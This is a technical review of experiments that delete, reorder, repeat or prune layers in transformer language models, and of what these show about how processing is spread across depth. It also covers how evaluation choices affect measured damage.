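Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages. They based this on 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows the evidence from deleting and swapping layers separately from the other evidence.

| Stage | Proposed work | Deleting or swapping layers | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins nearby tokens into words and names | severe harm at the first layer | attention mostly to nearby tokens |
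| Feature engineering | builds up features of meaning | little harm | a probe for word meaning is most accurate mid-model |
| Prediction ensembling | turns those features into candidates for the next token | little harm | predictions start to approach the final ones |
| Residual sharpening | removes unlikely candidates | severe harm at the last layer in some models | many neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens |

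The probe in the second row classified whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. For the third row, the researchers applied the model's final scoring step to the vectors of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. From about the middle of the model, the resulting probabilities became more concentrated and moved towards the final prediction. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens also begin to appear around the middle. They are most common at about 85% depth and then give way to neurons that lower scores.

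The interventions thus distinguish the ends of the model from its middle, but the evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages comes from the logit lens and counts of neurons. The evidence for the start of the fourth stage also comes mainly from neuron counts, since deletion and swapping have a distinct effect only at the last layer. The logit lens may also miss a word that a layer already encodes, if the final scoring step can't decode it in that form. In that case, the change at the midpoint would be in how the word is encoded.

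The scheme fits the idea that a model first processes its input and then produces its output, but it has no separate stage for grammar. In the closest test, probes on groups of score-raising neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing", sometimes better than the model's own top prediction did. These neurons therefore contain information about word endings, but the researchers did not damage them to see whether the endings would disappear.

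### What changes at the midpoint

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, provided the missing interventions. They ran mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B, ran them again without one layer, and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

change = ‖u − u'‖ / ‖u‖

Here u is the later layer's update in the intact model and u' is its update after the skip. A value of 0 means that the skip did not change the later layer's update. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the updates of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's next-token probabilities. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction without building on each other's results.

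In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only for the tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. If this also holds for grammar, it would help explain the conflicting results on agreement, since early layers would have to mark a noun as plural before late layers could use that mark to choose the verb.

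These results also suggest that, in longer texts, early damage should corrupt information that the model reuses for many later tokens, so one fault could disrupt a whole passage. Late damage should mostly cause separate errors, each affecting the token the model is about to write. Csordás and colleagues did not look at errors in the text, and most of their main results come from only ten problems. They also recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, which can exaggerate the typical effect.

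The models did not rely more on later layers for harder problems. The average layer, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. Small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a calculation, so a fixed depth is not inevitable.

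They also trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This gives some support to comparing models by relative depth, as damage studies do. It also fits a functional gradient in which a deeper model takes smaller steps along a similar path. However, both models start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions, so we should expect some match of this kind. Different model families also join word pieces at quite different relative depths.

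### Reversed, parallel and repeated layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made more drastic changes, rearranging an increasingly wide band of middle layers while leaving the first and last layers in place. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and with BERT. They compared the results on a scale where 0 was the score from guessing and 1 was the intact Llama model's score.

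Repeating the central layer in place of its neighbours did by far the most harm, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing. The other changes, from most to least harmful, were skipping the middle layers, running them in parallel, reversing their order and putting them in random order. With these changes, scores on most tests declined gradually as the researchers altered more layers. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order.

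Copies of one middle layer cannot replace the others, which shows that the middle layers do not all do the same work. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a layer pushed the vectors away from those the later layers normally receive. They compare this to a painter who keeps painting the same wheels on a canvas.

The parallel version has a complication that affects its interpretation. The researchers averaged the outputs of the M parallel layers, and each output includes the incoming vector h as well as the layer's update:

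average = h + [f1(h) + f2(h) + … + fM(h)] / M

Averaging the updates from ten layers reduces each one to a tenth of its normal size. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times improved the scores, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The researchers suggested that some layers contribute only after others have done their part. But the averaging formula predicts the same result even if every layer works independently, because restoring the updates to full size takes about as many passes as there are layers. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would show how much the order of the layers matters.

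The effect also depended on the task. Under most of the changes, scores fell fastest on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC), and more slowly on choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). Sun and colleagues conclude that the order of layers matters more for step-by-step reasoning than for tasks that mainly require meaning.

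They also give one example of an error. Asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes, Llama 2 with a few central layers run in parallel set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. It also left out the subject and verb, "Mishka spent", from two of the three lines where the intact model had written them. The omission might interest someone studying aphasia, but it could equally be a harmless abbreviation, and one answer can't show whether running layers in parallel affects grammar.

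### Removing a quarter or half of the layers

Developers remove layers to make models faster, a practice known as depth pruning. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of n layers that changes the direction of the residual stream least:

distance = (1/π) · arccos[(x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ ‖x_out‖)]

x_in is the vector that enters the block and x_out is the vector that leaves it, both taken at the last token. A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. The smallest distances were mostly in the deeper layers, but the last layer changed the vector a lot. After removing the chosen block, the researchers briefly trained the model on ordinary text, a step they call healing, to help the remaining layers work together.

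On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after 45–55% of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. The next-token loss of the healed models instead rose slowly and steadily from the start, without a jump where MMLU accuracy dropped. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell with any amount of pruning.

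Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, found a similar split without healing. They removed the layers whose input and output were most alike. In a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, removing 5 of the 32 layers left the MMLU score unchanged at 43.17 but raised perplexity from 8.03 to 11.42, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from 12.5% to 8.8%.

Removing more layers had very different effects on MMLU and on writing summaries. The next table compares ShortGPT with LaCo, an earlier method that merges similar layers instead of deleting them. Both removed about a quarter of each model. Higher scores are better.

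| Model | MMLU: intact | MMLU: deleted | MMLU: merged | Summaries: intact | Summaries: deleted | Summaries: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 19.4 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 53.9 | 45.8 | 31.5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 45.9 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 59.5 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 25.0 | 15.1 | 12.3 |

In both 7B models, deleting layers preserved much of the exam score but destroyed the ability to write summaries, while merging layers did the reverse (a double dissociation). Someone who had tried only deletion might have concluded that the removed layers matter for writing and hardly at all for knowledge, but merging would have suggested nearly the opposite. In the 13B models, deletion gave the better result on both tests. Men and colleagues took the merging figures from the original LaCo paper, so small differences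 in testing may also have contributed to the gaps between the methods.

Men and colleagues also removed each part of Llama 2 7B's last layer separately. Removing the attention part raised perplexity only from 7.60 to 7.65, but removing the feed-forward part raised it to 12.35. They suggest that the feed-forward part effectively belongs to the final scoring step. If so, damage there could directly disturb the choice of a token, whatever kind of language the model is producing.

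### How a test can create or hide an effect of depth

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured damage from removing a layer depends heavily on how the model is scored. The researchers removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested each altered model on the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

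Tests that compare probabilities, such as the minimal pairs for grammar, can miss damage that appears when the model generates text, because each generated token is another chance for an error. Suppose that removing a deep layer makes the model choose a wrong token 1% of the time, and that any wrong token spoils the answer. A one-token answer will still be right 99% of the time, but a 100-token answer will be right only 37% of the time (0.99^100). If removing an early layer makes 60% of tokens wrong, both lengths of answer will reveal the damage. Someone who tested only one-token answers might then conclude that only the early layers matter, while someone who tested 100-token answers might conclude that the model needs every layer.

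Song and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers are essential for reasoning and for keeping a long text coherent. But the 7B models' summaries collapsed too, and summarising a news report requires no calculation, so the length of the answer could plausibly explain the damage instead of the reasoning it requires. Scores could also fall if an answer is badly formatted and the scoring program fails to find it. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare long answers that need little reasoning with short ones that need a lot.

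Results on HellaSwag appear to conflict. Song and colleagues found that removing any one middle or late layer from Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed the score, whereas Gromov and colleagues found that any pruning lowered it. In *ShortGPT*, removing layers lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 71.3 to 53.0. The most likely reason for the conflict is the number of layers removed, since Song and colleagues removed one at a time and the other two studies removed blocks or large groups. The models also differed.

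The evidence on where reasoning takes place is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In Qwen3 8B, removing any of several layers, such as 6, 23 or 35, sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports the greatest sensitivity in middle and deep layers in one place, and in shallow and middle layers in another. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also places reasoning in higher layers, because vectors there differ more between quick answers and step-by-step ones. That study did not damage the model, and vectors that lead to different outputs must diverge somewhere before the end, wherever reasoning takes place.

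The isolated peaks in Qwen fit better with a few important components that happen to be in those layers than with a gradient or a module of several layers. A gradient would make neighbouring layers about equally important, and a module would produce a broad band of harm. In layer 35, the last one, removing some single attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. Similarly, a few heads in layer 8 of the first Llama 7B model contributed more than the rest to looking up a value in a list, although removing any one of them lowered accuracy by no more than about 5 points.

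### Redundancy that depends on the method

*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that each model has a fixed set of unnecessary layers. The researchers divided the layers into groups and removed every possible combination of groups, which gave about 53,000 pruned models from four families. They tested these models both with and without a repair, in which a linear map (a single matrix of fixed weights) replaces the missing layers. The best layers to remove were spread over separate parts of the model without repair, but formed one continuous block with it.

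Removing neighbouring layers together evidently causes extra harm, and a simple linear step can make up for much of it. This would be expected if neighbouring layers have related functions, whether they belong to a gradient or to one module. A layer that looks necessary can therefore turn out to look unnecessary once the linear step is added.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, compared several search methods and several calibration set-ups, which determine how the search measures the harm from removing a layer. The set-up affected which layers appeared unnecessary much more than the search method did. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that redundancy also depends on the model's architecture and is not confined to one range of depth.

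*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why many parts of deep layers can be removed. Some attention heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. These heads are concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them barely changes scores. In the first layers, the pattern varies between models.

*QTALE* (2026) notes that removing more than about 20% of the layers typically reduces accuracy greatly. *SimDiff* (2026) reports keeping over 91% of Llama 2 7B's performance after removing 25% of its layers, using a criterion that also accounts for how much each layer changes its input. An average like this could still hide a collapse on one task, as the summaries show.

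### Models trained to reuse layers

Repeating a layer ruins an ordinary model, but developers can train a model to run the same layers many times. *LoopCD* (2026) describes one such looped model, Huginn-0125, which has two layers at the start, four that it runs 32 times, and two at the end. Each token therefore passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 steps, although the model has only eight different layers. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) applies a similar design to an existing model, OLMo 2 1B, by training it further with a varying number of passes. Repetition therefore fails in Llama 2 partly because none of its layers ever received its own output during training.

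Both designs keep separate layers for the start and the end, which fits the finding that these layers are special in ordinary models. However, a looped model called Ouro has no separate layers before its loop, so this arrangement is not strictly required.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a looped model repeats the same stages of processing in every pass through the loop, and that each pass resembles the full depth of an ordinary model. A layer's work depends more on its place within the loop than on how many steps came before. If researchers damaged these steps one at a time, the mix of errors might change in repeated cycles rather than in one gradual shift from input to output.

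Looped models could also help researchers separate the effect of damaging particular weights from the effect of how many steps follow the damage. In an ordinary model, early and late layers differ in both. In a looped model, researchers could damage the same layer on pass 3 or on pass 30. If the kind of error stayed the same, the layer's weights would be responsible for it, but if it changed, the number of remaining steps would matter.

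### What the middle layers can still contain

These experiments are evidence against the idea that a model's layers form separate modules that work in a strict sequence. If a block of layers for grammar had to finish before a block for meaning could start, reversing the middle layers should have destroyed the model's ability to choose sensible continuations, but the scores declined gradually. Some models, such as Qwen, have isolated layers that are sensitive to damage, but this doesn't show that the layers form such a sequence.

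A functional gradient, in which the work layers do changes gradually with depth, fits the results better. If neighbouring layers do overlapping work, the model can lose one of them or run two in the wrong order without much harm, but copies of one layer can't replace a wide range of others. The distinct first and last layers are consistent with this, since the gradient can lie between them.

Modules with several similar layers would also withstand the loss of one layer, so deleting single layers can't rule them out. A better test would replace one layer at a time with copies of other layers at varying distances from it. If the layers form a gradient, the harm should grow steadily with distance. If they form modules, copies from the same module should do little harm, and copies from just beyond its boundary should do much more. Sun and colleagues widened the range of layers and increased the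 number of copies at the same time, so their results can't distinguish a gradient from modules.

Accuracy scores also reveal little about which kinds of error a model makes. Suppose that one token in 50 is a verb whose form depends on a distant subject. A damaged model that got all these verbs wrong but was otherwise unchanged would still make the same prediction for 98% of tokens, and so would seem very robust. Lad and colleagues' altered models lost between 5% and 28% of their original predictions, and the paper does not sort the changes by type. After "two", for example, a model that used to predict "cats" might now predict "cat", "dogs" or a meaningless fragment. Sorting such changes by type and layer would show whether deletion affects form, grammar and meaning at different depths, without any new damage experiments.
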